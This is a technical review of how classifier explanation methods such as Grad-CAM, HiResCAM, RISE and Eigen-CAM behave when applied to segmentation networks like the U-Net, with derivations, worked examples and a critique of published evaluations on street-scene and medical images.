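# Do explanation methods built for image classifiers work on segmentation and encoder-decoder networks?

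## How classifier explanations work and what changes when a network outputs a map

An explanation method for a vision network turns some of the numbers inside the network into a picture, so that a person can judge why the network gave its output. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2018 and were designed for image classifiers, which give one label, such as "goldfish" or "fireboat", to a whole image. A segmentation network instead labels every pixel, so its output is itself a map (this pixel is liver, that one is tumour). A depth-estimation network gives every pixel a distance. Such tasks are called dense prediction.

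The methods used to explain dense prediction mostly come from work on classifiers. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) found only a few works on explaining the segmentation of 2D images, and none on 3D scans. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still presents the standard heatmaps as ways to explain a class score. Whether these methods are valid for dense prediction depends on what they compute, so this section first describes how they work on classifiers.

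### Inside a convolutional classifier

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At every position the network computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter, and these sums form a feature map. A layer has many filters and therefore many feature maps, one per channel. After a convolution, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the map's width and height. A unit deep in the network therefore depends on a large patch of the image and may respond to something fairly complex, like fur or a wheel.

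The grid shrinks along the way. In VGG-16, a standard classifier, an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as feature maps of 14 by 14 at the last convolutional layer. The final layers then mix all positions together and output one raw score per class, the logit $S_c$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}$$

By this stage, the output is only a label such as "cat", which carries no information about where the cat is. Much of the appeal of a heatmap for a classifier is that it restores the location.

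### Feature visualization and activation grids

One family of methods makes pictures of what a part of the network responds to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for an image $I$ that gives a class the highest possible logit:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps pixel values from growing without limit. The search starts from a blank image. At each step, the computer calculates how the score would change with each pixel and adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. This procedure, called gradient ascent, uses gradients as training does, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit rather than the probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

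The target can also be a single unit or a whole channel rather than a class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied the procedure to both inside InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. Plain gradient ascent fails there because it produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing. The noise seems to arise partly because pooling and strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The remedies all constrain the image. One can penalize fine detail, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image before each step so that only robust patterns survive, or search only among images that a second model rates as realistic. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell how much of the picture came from the network and how much from the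 constraint.

A single optimized image can also mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. For one unit of InceptionV1, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the optimization had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

An activation grid applies the same idea position by position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) treats a layer's activations as a block of numbers with two axes for position and one for channels. At each position, the values of all channels form a vector $v$, perhaps 512 numbers long. Gradient ascent then adjusts a small image so that its own activation vector $h$ points the same way, by maximizing the dot product $h \cdot v$. The grid places each small image at the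 position its vector came from, so where the photograph has a dog's ear, the grid shows something ear-like. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a variant that gives direction more weight than strength, $(h \cdot v)^{n+1} / (\lVert h \rVert \lVert v \rVert)^n$.

In any network, these grids show what a layer detected but not whether the output depended on it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful to people, for reasons they were still investigating. A network that outlines tumours may not have such units.

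### Attribution: from input gradients to RISE

The other family starts from a particular image and divides responsibility for one output among its pixels or regions. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from the simplest case. If the score were linear, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

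$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}$$

The heatmap shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The map tends to be noisy. A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change, so a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the score has already levelled off. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also questions whether individual pixels are the right unit for an explanation, since the meaning of one pixel depends so heavily on its neighbours.

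Class activation mapping, or CAM, moves the question to the last feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used classifiers with a special ending, in which the network adds up each feature map $f_k$ over all positions and computes the logit as a weighted sum of the totals. The order of the two steps does not matter. One can just as well weight and combine the maps first, separately at each position $u$, which gives a heatmap $H_c$, and add up the positions afterwards:

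$$H_c(u) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(u), \qquad S_c = \sum_u H_c(u)$$

So the cells of the heatmap add up exactly to the logit. Few attribution methods have such a clear justification, but it applies only to cells of the last layer. Stretching the small map over the photograph assumes that each cell represents the pixels beneath it, although a deep unit depends on a much larger patch. The method also needs that special ending. For other classifiers, Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain, which mostly lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

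Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights $w_k^c$ with averaged gradients, which exist in any network of this type. For a class with logit $y^c$ and feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

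The weight $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how strongly channel $k$ raises the score for class $c$. The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by a ReLU, enlarged to the size of the image. Suppose a layer has two channels. One responds to fur, with value 4 in the top left corner, and has an average gradient of 0.5 for "cat"; the other responds to wheels, with value 3 in the bottom right, and has an average gradient of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right, so only the fur remains after the ReLU. In a network that already has the final layers CAM requires, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor.

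Two choices in this recipe cause problems later. The first is the use of the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues chose because they expected it to combine high-level content with the remaining spatial detail. The second is the averaging step, which keeps only one number per channel and so discards where in the feature map the gradient was large. Selvaraju and colleagues also remarked that $y^c$ could be any differentiable activation, such as a word in a caption, and this is the formal justification for applying Grad-CAM to tasks other than image classification.

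The Grad-CAM paper gave modest evidence that its maps reflect the network's behaviour. It compared them with a reference made by covering patches of the image and measuring the change in the score. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified input gradient. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak.

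Covering patches is the simplest perturbation method: change the input and watch the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed it into a procedure that needs no access to the inside of the network. They multiplied the image by thousands of random masks $m_i$, recorded the class probability $f$ each time, and averaged the masks with those probabilities as weights. For a pixel $p$, with $N$ masks and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ the average mask value:

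$$R(p) \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[m]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot m_i)\, m_i(p)$$

A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible. Each mask starts as a random 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, which the program enlarges smoothly to avoid sharp edges and then shifts at random. The method is slow because it uses thousands of masks per image (4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet-50), and its maps are sometimes noisy. Any method that hides pixels also gives the network images that differ from those it was trained on. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon, whatever the patch contains.

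### The U-Net

A segmentation network must preserve location. The most common design in medical imaging is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox built to outline cells and their membranes in microscope images (*U-Net*, 2015). Its first half, the encoder, looks like a classifier. It repeats two 3-by-3 convolutions and a pooling step that halves the resolution, and the number of channels doubles after each pooling step. The layer at the bottom, called the bottleneck, has the coarsest grid and the widest view of the image.

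The second half of the network is the decoder. Each step enlarges the feature maps and halves the number of channels, then attaches the encoder's feature maps from the same level and applies two more convolutions. The link that carries the encoder's maps across is called a skip connection. The bottleneck is too coarse to place a boundary, so the decoder gets context from the level below and fine detail from the skip connection. After the last step, a 1-by-1 convolution turns the 64 values at each pixel into one logit per class, and softmax works on every pixel separately. The original network has 23 convolutional layers.

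### What changes when the output is a map

Every attribution method described above needs a single number to explain, a target scalar: something to differentiate, or to record while masks cover the image. A classifier offers an obvious one, the logit of the predicted class. A segmentation network with a 256-by-256 output has 65,536 logits for each class, and someone has to reduce them to one. The usual way is to pick a target region $M$ of output pixels and add up the logits $y^c_{ij}$ inside it:

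$$s = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, put this sum into the Grad-CAM formula. Humer, Elharty and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Attribution-based Explanations for Image Segmentation*, added a layer that does the reduction inside the network. It multiplies the output by a mask and averages what remains, so the extended network resembles a classifier and existing methods can be applied to it unchanged. They tried this only with Grad-CAM and left it to later work to verify that other methods behave as expected.

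Summing over $M$ instead of averaging only changes the brightness of a Grad-CAM map, but the choice of $M$ changes what the map explains. If $M$ covers everything the network labelled as a lesion, the heatmap explains all lesions at once, and *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) objects that a doctor may want an explanation for just one. If $M$ is the entire output, the heatmap also explains the background. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) used the mean logit over the whole output because it keeps the most information. Their U-Net locates the tip of a fatigue crack in measurements of how a metal sheet deforms, and the training labels mark that tip as a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. On a map of 65,536 pixels, more than 99.9 percent of the terms in such a mean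 come from pixels outside that patch. Talies and colleagues found that the heatmaps changed with the choice of score, even within one CAM method.

The output of a segmentation network is also a localization already, which makes a good-looking heatmap cheap. The last layer of the U-Net shows this exactly. There each logit is a weighted sum of the final feature maps at the same pixel, $y^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} + b^c$. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is therefore $w^c_k$ inside $M$ and zero outside, and its average over the $Z$ positions is $\frac{|M|}{Z} w^c_k$, where $|M|$ is the number of pixels in $M$. Grad-CAM then gives

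$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{|M|}{Z} \, (y^c_{ij} - b^c) \Big)$$

This is the network's own logit map, shifted by a constant, clipped and rescaled. It will cover the predicted organ but doesn't show how the network found it. Choosing a different target region changes only the map's brightness. It is at least mildly surprising when a classifier's heatmap lands on the object, since nobody trained the network to locate anything, but a segmentation network's heatmap may overlap the object only because it repeats the prediction.

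So the last layer, the natural choice for a classifier, is a poor one here, and there is no obvious replacement. The bottleneck has the richest content but the coarsest grid, and the early encoder has the reverse. Talies and colleagues, whose U-Net has nine candidate blocks, found the final decoder layers uninformative and averaged heatmaps over encoder blocks. They report that the resulting heatmap depends on which blocks one picks. A researcher therefore has a lot of freedom to choose the layer that gives the most convincing image.

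Skip connections add a difficulty that classifiers of the VGG type do not have. In such a classifier all information about the image passes through the last convolutional layer, so a map of that layer leaves no route out. In a U-Net the target scalar depends on the bottleneck $B$ and also on the encoder maps $E_1, E_2, \dots$ that travel through the skips. By the chain rule its sensitivity to the input $x$ is

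$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial B}\frac{dB}{dx} + \sum_l \frac{\partial s}{\partial E_l}\frac{dE_l}{dx}$$

Grad-CAM at the bottleneck uses only $\partial s / \partial B$, so its heatmap omits evidence that reached the output through a skip connection and doesn't show how much it omits. Input gradients and RISE cover every route because they work from the image itself, but they don't separate the contributions of different routes. Talies and colleagues suspect that skip connections are one reason CAM methods disagreed more on their network than is usual for classifiers, but they did not test this.

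Talies and colleagues nonetheless conclude that CAM techniques can explain segmentation models. On their crack-tip network, gradient-based variants, including Grad-CAM, clearly beat variants without gradients at identifying pixels whose corruption damaged the prediction. The comparison used one trained network and one task, and they warn against drawing general guidance from it. It also ranks the methods against each other, which doesn't establish that the best one is right.

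### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two senses of a "right" explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but the distinction applies here unchanged.

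Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph of a car on a road as "car". Suppose it relied mostly on the road, because cars in its training images usually stood on one. A heatmap over the car would then be unfaithful, even though it looks right. A test that scores heatmaps by their overlap with the car would still rank it above a faithful heatmap over the road, which looks like a mistake.

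People therefore cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also rule out testing against human-made labels, because labels record what a model should do, and an explanation must also work when the model is wrong. In organ segmentation, this excludes the most convenient standard for comparison, an expert's outline of the organ.

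Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the network or its input. In a randomization test, they replace the learned weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. In a deletion test, they remove the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output it explains decreases.

An experiment in the crack-tip work bears on this distinction, although it was designed to improve training. Talies and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded a U-Net when its heatmap, produced by a variant of Grad-CAM called Grad-CAM++, resembled a chosen target image. One target was the region of high stress around a crack tip, where a physicist would look. Another was deliberately useless, a small square in the bottom right corner. They trained ten networks for each target. With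 the corner target, the heatmaps shifted towards the corner, though they matched it less closely than the other heatmaps matched the stress region. Segmentation did not suffer, with an average validation loss of 0.70 against 0.72 for networks trained without the added term. On a deletion test, where lower is better, the heatmaps worsened from 0.47 to 0.59 with the corner target and improved from 0.51 to 0.36 with the stress target. Results varied widely between networks, and a deletion test is only a proxy, but accurate segmentation evidently does not guarantee a reliable heatmap.

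Two heatmaps from the same group show how hard such maps can be to interpret. Two networks placed a crack tip in similar positions, but Grad-CAM highlighted the crack's path for one and the area ahead of the tip for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption in the literature that two models that make the same predictions must reason alike. Under that assumption, the differing maps are evidence against Grad-CAM. Talies and colleagues instead treat the maps as accurate and infer that the networks rely on different cues. That is quite possible, but the heatmaps alone cannot confirm it.

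Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must sometimes deviate from it. They called for measuring the degree of faithfulness by model, task and even input, so that a method could be judged faithful enough for one use but not for another. Researchers have not yet settled on such measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models, because each test relies on its own assumptions, and conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

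## Grad-CAM applied to segmentation of street scenes and abdominal CT

Vinogradova and colleagues extended Grad-CAM to segmentation in a two-page conference abstract in 2020. Several later methods start from the abstract's formula, and later users have copied its choice of layer.

### Seg-Grad-CAM on Cityscapes

With the sum of the logits over the target region $M$ in place of the classifier's single logit, the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ becomes

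$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

and the heatmap is again $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the weight for a region equals the sum of the weights its pixels would have one at a time. Before the ReLU, the heatmap for a car is therefore the heatmaps for all the car's pixels added together.

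The choice of region $M$ affects only the weights in this formula. The feature maps $A^k$ are computed from the whole image and don't depend on $M$. In a U-Net with 1,024 channels at the bottleneck, changing the region can therefore change only 1,024 weights, none of which encodes a position.

Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a class label for every pixel, and examined heatmaps from different layers. Heatmaps from the first convolutional layers showed edge-like patterns, while those from the bottleneck were the ones they judged most informative. Between the bottleneck and the output, the heatmaps looked more and more like the logits of the chosen class and the finished segmentation.

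In one example, they explained the prediction for a single pixel of the class Flat, which covers road surfaces. The bottleneck heatmap mostly highlighted other pixels of the same class, which they called plausible. They also noted that the heatmap can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its logit. The pixel determines the weights of the feature maps, but the weighted maps add to the heatmap wherever they are active. The method can therefore highlight places that had no influence on the explained pixel. This failure of faithfulness follows from the formula, without any experiment. They suggested that later work could restrict the heatmap to the relevant area.

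In the other example, the class was Sky and $M$ was the whole image. The brightest area of the heatmap was a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues suggested that trees may be highly informative for predicting sky, which is plausible because branches often border on it. But averaging could produce the same heatmap. Suppose a bottleneck channel responds to foliage against a bright background and raises the Sky logit in the gaps beside the leaves. Its average weight is positive, so the heatmap is bright wherever the channel is active, including the middle of the tree, where the same channel might lower the Sky logit. Covering the tree and measuring the Sky logits around it would help to distinguish these explanations. The abstract contains no quantitative test, though Vinogradova and colleagues hoped to run one later on a synthetic dataset.

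### Putting position back

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, objected mainly to the averaging step in Seg-Grad-CAM. They argued that if the region to explain lies in the bottom right corner, the top left corner is unlikely to have affected it, yet Seg-Grad-CAM gives a channel the same weight in both places. They took their remedy from work on classifiers.

That remedy is HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed after noticing that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights locations a classifier did not use. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

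$$L^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at two positions, and the gradient is +1 at one and −1 at the other. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the heatmap. HiResCAM gives +3 and −3, so one position counts for the class and the other against it.

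For one kind of classifier, Draelos and Carin proved that this map is exact. The last convolutional layer must feed a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each channel and position:

$$y^c = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_{k,ij} \, A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_{k,ij}$, so each cell of the HiResCAM map is that position's contribution to the logit, and the cells sum to the logit minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces every weight in a channel with the channel's mean weight, so it can highlight a cell whose contribution is zero or negative. In networks with the final layers that CAM requires, HiResCAM also reduces to CAM, because the weights don't vary with position.

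The experiments in that paper all concern classifiers. Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM strayed from the locations the network used on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, but their reference was the HiResCAM map, so HiResCAM's error was zero by construction. They also had crowd workers compare the two methods' heatmaps for 250 pairs of image and class, with five workers per pair. For most of the 20 classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with the objects' true outlines. Its mean intersection over union (the area two masks share, divided by the area they cover together) was 31.8 percent on one network and 29.4 percent on the other, compared with 29.1 and 28.9 percent for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM therefore looked better to people and scored higher on overlap even though it misstated the network's computation.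 Draelos and Carin concluded that nobody should use such overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct.

Seg-XRes-CAM applies the same idea to a target region, with $s$ as the sum of logits over $M$, and adds an adjustable amount of averaging:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big] \odot A^k \Big)$$

"Pool" takes the mean or the maximum of the gradient within windows of a chosen size, and "Up" enlarges the result to the original grid size. With a window of one cell, this is HiResCAM before the ReLU. With mean pooling over the whole map, it is Seg-Grad-CAM. A small window also removes most of the receptive-field problem, because the gradient is zero at any cell that cannot influence $M$.

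Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*. Their Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM has no pooling step, which makes it equivalent to Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one cell.

### A worked example at the last layer

The difference between averaged and elementwise weights is easiest to see at the final 1-by-1 convolution, where Grad-CAM reproduces the logit map. Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 pixels, with weights 1 and 0.5 for the class and no bias:

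$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad y = A^1 + 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $M$ be the top-left pixel, whose logit is 4. The gradient with respect to $A^1$ is 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so its average over the four cells is 0.25. For $A^2$ the average is 0.125. Seg-Grad-CAM returns

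$$0.25\,A^1 + 0.125\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the logit map divided by 4. Now let $M$ be the bottom-right pixel. The gradients move to another cell, but their averages are still 0.25 and 0.125, and the heatmap is identical. Its brightest cell is the top left, which had no part in the bottom-right logit: if someone set every feature there to zero, that logit would still be 2.

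The elementwise version gives a different map for each region:

$$M = \text{top left}: \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M = \text{bottom right}: \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It returns the logit inside $M$ and zero elsewhere. With max pooling over the full 2-by-2 window, Seg-XRes-CAM would return the whole logit map undivided, again for either choice of $M$.

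At this layer, both methods just reproduce the segmentation output. The elementwise result is correct, but it adds nothing for a user who already has the segmentation.

### Why the guarantee stops before the bottleneck

The final 1-by-1 convolution meets the condition of the HiResCAM proof because only a weighted sum lies between the feature maps and the logits. In a U-Net, HiResCAM is therefore exact at this layer, but its maps there are uninformative. Users mostly want maps from the bottleneck, where the proof does not apply. Draelos and Carin wrote that HiResCAM has no guarantee for architectures the proof does not cover, and that they knew of no gradient-based method that could offer one for an arbitrary network or layer.

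To see what goes wrong, consider a decoder built from convolutions, ReLUs and enlargement steps. For any given image it behaves like a linear function, because each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. The score therefore splits exactly into three parts:

$$s = \sum \frac{\partial s}{\partial B} \odot B \; + \; \sum_l \sum \frac{\partial s}{\partial E_l} \odot E_l \; + \; \beta$$

$B$ and $E_l$ are again the activations of the bottleneck and the skip connections, and $\beta$ is the combined effect of the biases. The inner sums run over all channels and positions. An elementwise heatmap at the bottleneck contains only the first part, which can be much larger or smaller than the score.

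Even the first part is hard to interpret as a contribution. A network reduced to a single output, $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + e - 3)$, shows why, with $b = 2$ from the bottleneck and $e = 2$ from a skip connection. The score is 1 and both gradients are 1. The bottleneck map assigns $b$ a value of 2, twice the score, but removing $b$ lowers the score by only 1 because the ReLU cannot go below zero. If $e$ were 0, the gradient would be zero and the map would assign $b$ a value of 0. When the path to the output is purely linear, the product of gradient and activation equals the drop in the score when the activation is set to zero, but a ReLU on the path is enough to break that equality.

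Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image adds the same uncertainty as in CAM. After four pooling steps, each bottleneck cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but its value may depend on pixels well outside that block.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, turned the exactness requirement into a criterion for segmentation. They call an explanation conservative if, for every output pixel, the contributions of all positions add up to that pixel's logit. Seg-Grad-CAM fails this criterion because it averages the gradient, and Seg-XRes-CAM fails for the same reason whenever it pools the gradient. The final ReLU also breaks the sum and hides evidence against the class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues add that even the unaveraged version needs a linear approximation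 that U-Nets don't generally permit, which they attribute to max-pooling and the concatenation of skip connections. But concatenation is linear. It causes a problem because it brings in the second part of the sum above, which a map of one layer leaves out.

Their criterion is stricter than many users need, since a map could rank regions correctly without its values summing to any particular total. But comparing maps between layers or networks, as they wanted to do, requires a common scale. They illustrated the problem with a road scene in which Seg-Grad-CAM, applied to an early layer, showed nearly every pixel contributing to the class Road Marks. Without the averaging, the map looked far more sensible, but they warned that this did not make it conservative.

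### How researchers choose the layer

Because the last layer is a poor choice, researchers commonly apply Grad-CAM to the bottleneck instead. This preference comes largely from the Cityscapes abstract, where it was based on how some heatmaps from one U-Net looked.

The preference then spread by citation. *Quantification of geogrid lateral restraint using transparent sand* (2022), a civil-engineering paper, used a U-Net to pick out sand particles. It took its heatmaps from the final convolutional layer of the encoder and cited the Cityscapes abstract for the claim that encoder layers are typically the most informative. Rheude and colleagues also cited the abstract when they described the deepest layer as the common choice. They printed the maps from every level of their U-Net for one street scene but offered no test for choosing among them. Hasany and colleagues used the bottleneck throughout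 and called the layer a hyperparameter, a setting left to the user. Talies and colleagues used encoder layers with Grad-CAM++.

Some current work still applies Grad-CAM to the decoder. In *PEFT-MedSAM*, Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026) adapted a large pre-trained model to outline skin lesions in close-up photographs. For the explanations, they applied Grad-CAM to the decoder of their baseline U-Net. They scored the heatmaps with the pointing game, which counts a hit if a heatmap's brightest point falls inside the expert's outline. The brightest point did so in 510 of 519 validation images (98.27 percent), which they present as objective evidence that the network attends to the lesion.

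That U-Net had a mean Dice score of 0.87 on the same task. The brightest point of its logit map is the pixel it most confidently labels "lesion", and with segmentations that accurate, this pixel will nearly always lie inside the outline. A decoder heatmap that largely repeats the logits would therefore score close to 100 percent, regardless of what the network used to find the lesion. Running the pointing game on the logit map itself would be an easy way to check whether Grad-CAM does any better.

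### Comparisons by eye on photographs, CT scans and X-rays

Hasany and colleagues tested their method on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and on abdominal CT slices from the Synapse dataset. They used DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, for the photographs, and both a U-Net and UNETR, which has a transformer encoder, for the CT slices. A transformer combines information from across the whole image, so the position of a bottleneck cell in UNETR is an even weaker guide to where the cell's information came from.

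They used RISE, which hides random parts of the image, as a reference. They adapted it by weighting each mask by the Dice score between the region's prediction on the masked image and its prediction on the original. They compared maps for a point on one of several cars, one of two birds, part of a stomach and part of a liver. They reported that Seg-Grad-CAM's maps depended little on the chosen region. Seg-XRes-CAM's maps were more local and seemed to agree better with RISE's.

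RISE is a reasonable reference because it records how the output responds to real changes in the input. But the comparison relied on a visual impression of four examples, with no measure of agreement. Hasany and colleagues used 2,000 masks for each RISE map, at most half as many as in the original RISE paper, although they warn that too few masks tend to give spurious maps. Locality also does not prove that a map is good, for the same reason that overlap with the object does not.

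In a small numerical test in the same paper, Hasany and colleagues kept only the part of a photograph where the heatmap exceeded 0.2, blanked out the rest, and ran the network again. A high Dice score between the new and original predictions means that the highlighted part was enough to reproduce the result. On two sample photographs, max pooling kept more of the image than mean pooling and reached higher Dice scores, and on one of them mean pooling could fail completely. Keeping more of an image makes its segmentation easier to reproduce, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that max pooling produces a more faithful map.

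Rheude and colleagues trained U-Nets on Cityscapes, kidney CT scans from KiTS23 and panoramic dental X-rays. For the car class, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street, while their elementwise version highlighted only pixels related to cars. The difference was clearer in the medical images, where only the elementwise maps concentrated around the chosen wisdom tooth, kidney or tumour. They concluded that their method explains the network more accurately.

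The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the new maps lie closer to the segmented object. An elementwise map tends to do so anyway, because the gradient of a region's score is usually strongest near the region. Rheude and colleagues also found that the maps become less explainable where the segmentation contains errors, which is where a doctor would most want an explanation. They left quantitative tests to future work. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) later criticised the Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM papers for relying on visual comparison, and measured both methods with deletion tests.

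### Seg-Eigen-CAM and a test on 4,411 photographs

*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) reports a larger numerical comparison. Its method builds on Eigen-CAM, which uses no gradients. Eigen-CAM arranges a layer's activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, finds the combination of channels that accounts for most of the variation, and maps its strength at each position. The map is the same for every class, a serious drawback in a scene with many objects.

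Chung and Ying therefore multiply the activations by the size of their gradients first:

$$G = \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial A} \right| \odot A, \qquad G = U \Sigma V^T, \qquad L = G V_1$$

The middle expression is the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into its main patterns, and $V_1$ is the strongest pattern. Its sign is arbitrary, so the map can come out inverted. The method flips the map whenever its most negative value is larger in magnitude than its most positive one.

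Both steps have drawbacks. Taking absolute values erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The flipping rule assumes that in a good heatmap the strongest response belongs to the target. With this rule, the Dice score in a keep-only test rose from 0.44 to 0.84 for zebras but fell from 0.54 to 0.48 for dining tables.

The main experiment used 4,411 COCO photographs and three pre-trained networks. The target was the class covering the largest area of each photograph. Chung and Ying kept every pixel with a heatmap value above zero, blanked out the others and compared the new prediction with the original. The table gives the mean Dice score, followed by the mean share of the image that remained.

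| Network | Eigen-CAM | Seg-Grad-CAM | Seg-XRes-CAM | Seg-Eigen-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabV3 | 0.49 (50%) | 0.75 (46%) | 0.80 (69%) | 0.69 (18%) |
| PSPNet | 0.47 (49%) | 0.79 (68%) | 0.81 (69%) | 0.69 (20%) |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.44 (39%) | 0.54 (30%) | 0.60 (51%) | 0.55 (16%) |

Seg-XRes-CAM has the highest Dice scores, but on two of the networks it also kept far more of the image than Seg-Grad-CAM, even though its maps look more local. The threshold probably explains part of this mismatch, since a cut-off at zero includes even the faintest responses, which viewers overlook.

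Seg-Eigen-CAM kept the smallest share of the image and lost only some accuracy. Chung and Ying summarise this trade-off by dividing the Dice score by the share of the image kept. Their method scores clearly highest, with a mean of 5.34 on DeepLabV3 against 1.88 for Seg-Grad-CAM and 1.19 for Seg-XRes-CAM. However, the ratio strongly favours small heatmaps. A heatmap that kept 3 percent of an image and reproduced the segmentation badly, with a Dice score of 0.3, would score 10. Eigen-CAM also averaged 1.19 on DeepLabV3, the same as Seg-XRes-CAM, despite a much lower Dice score.

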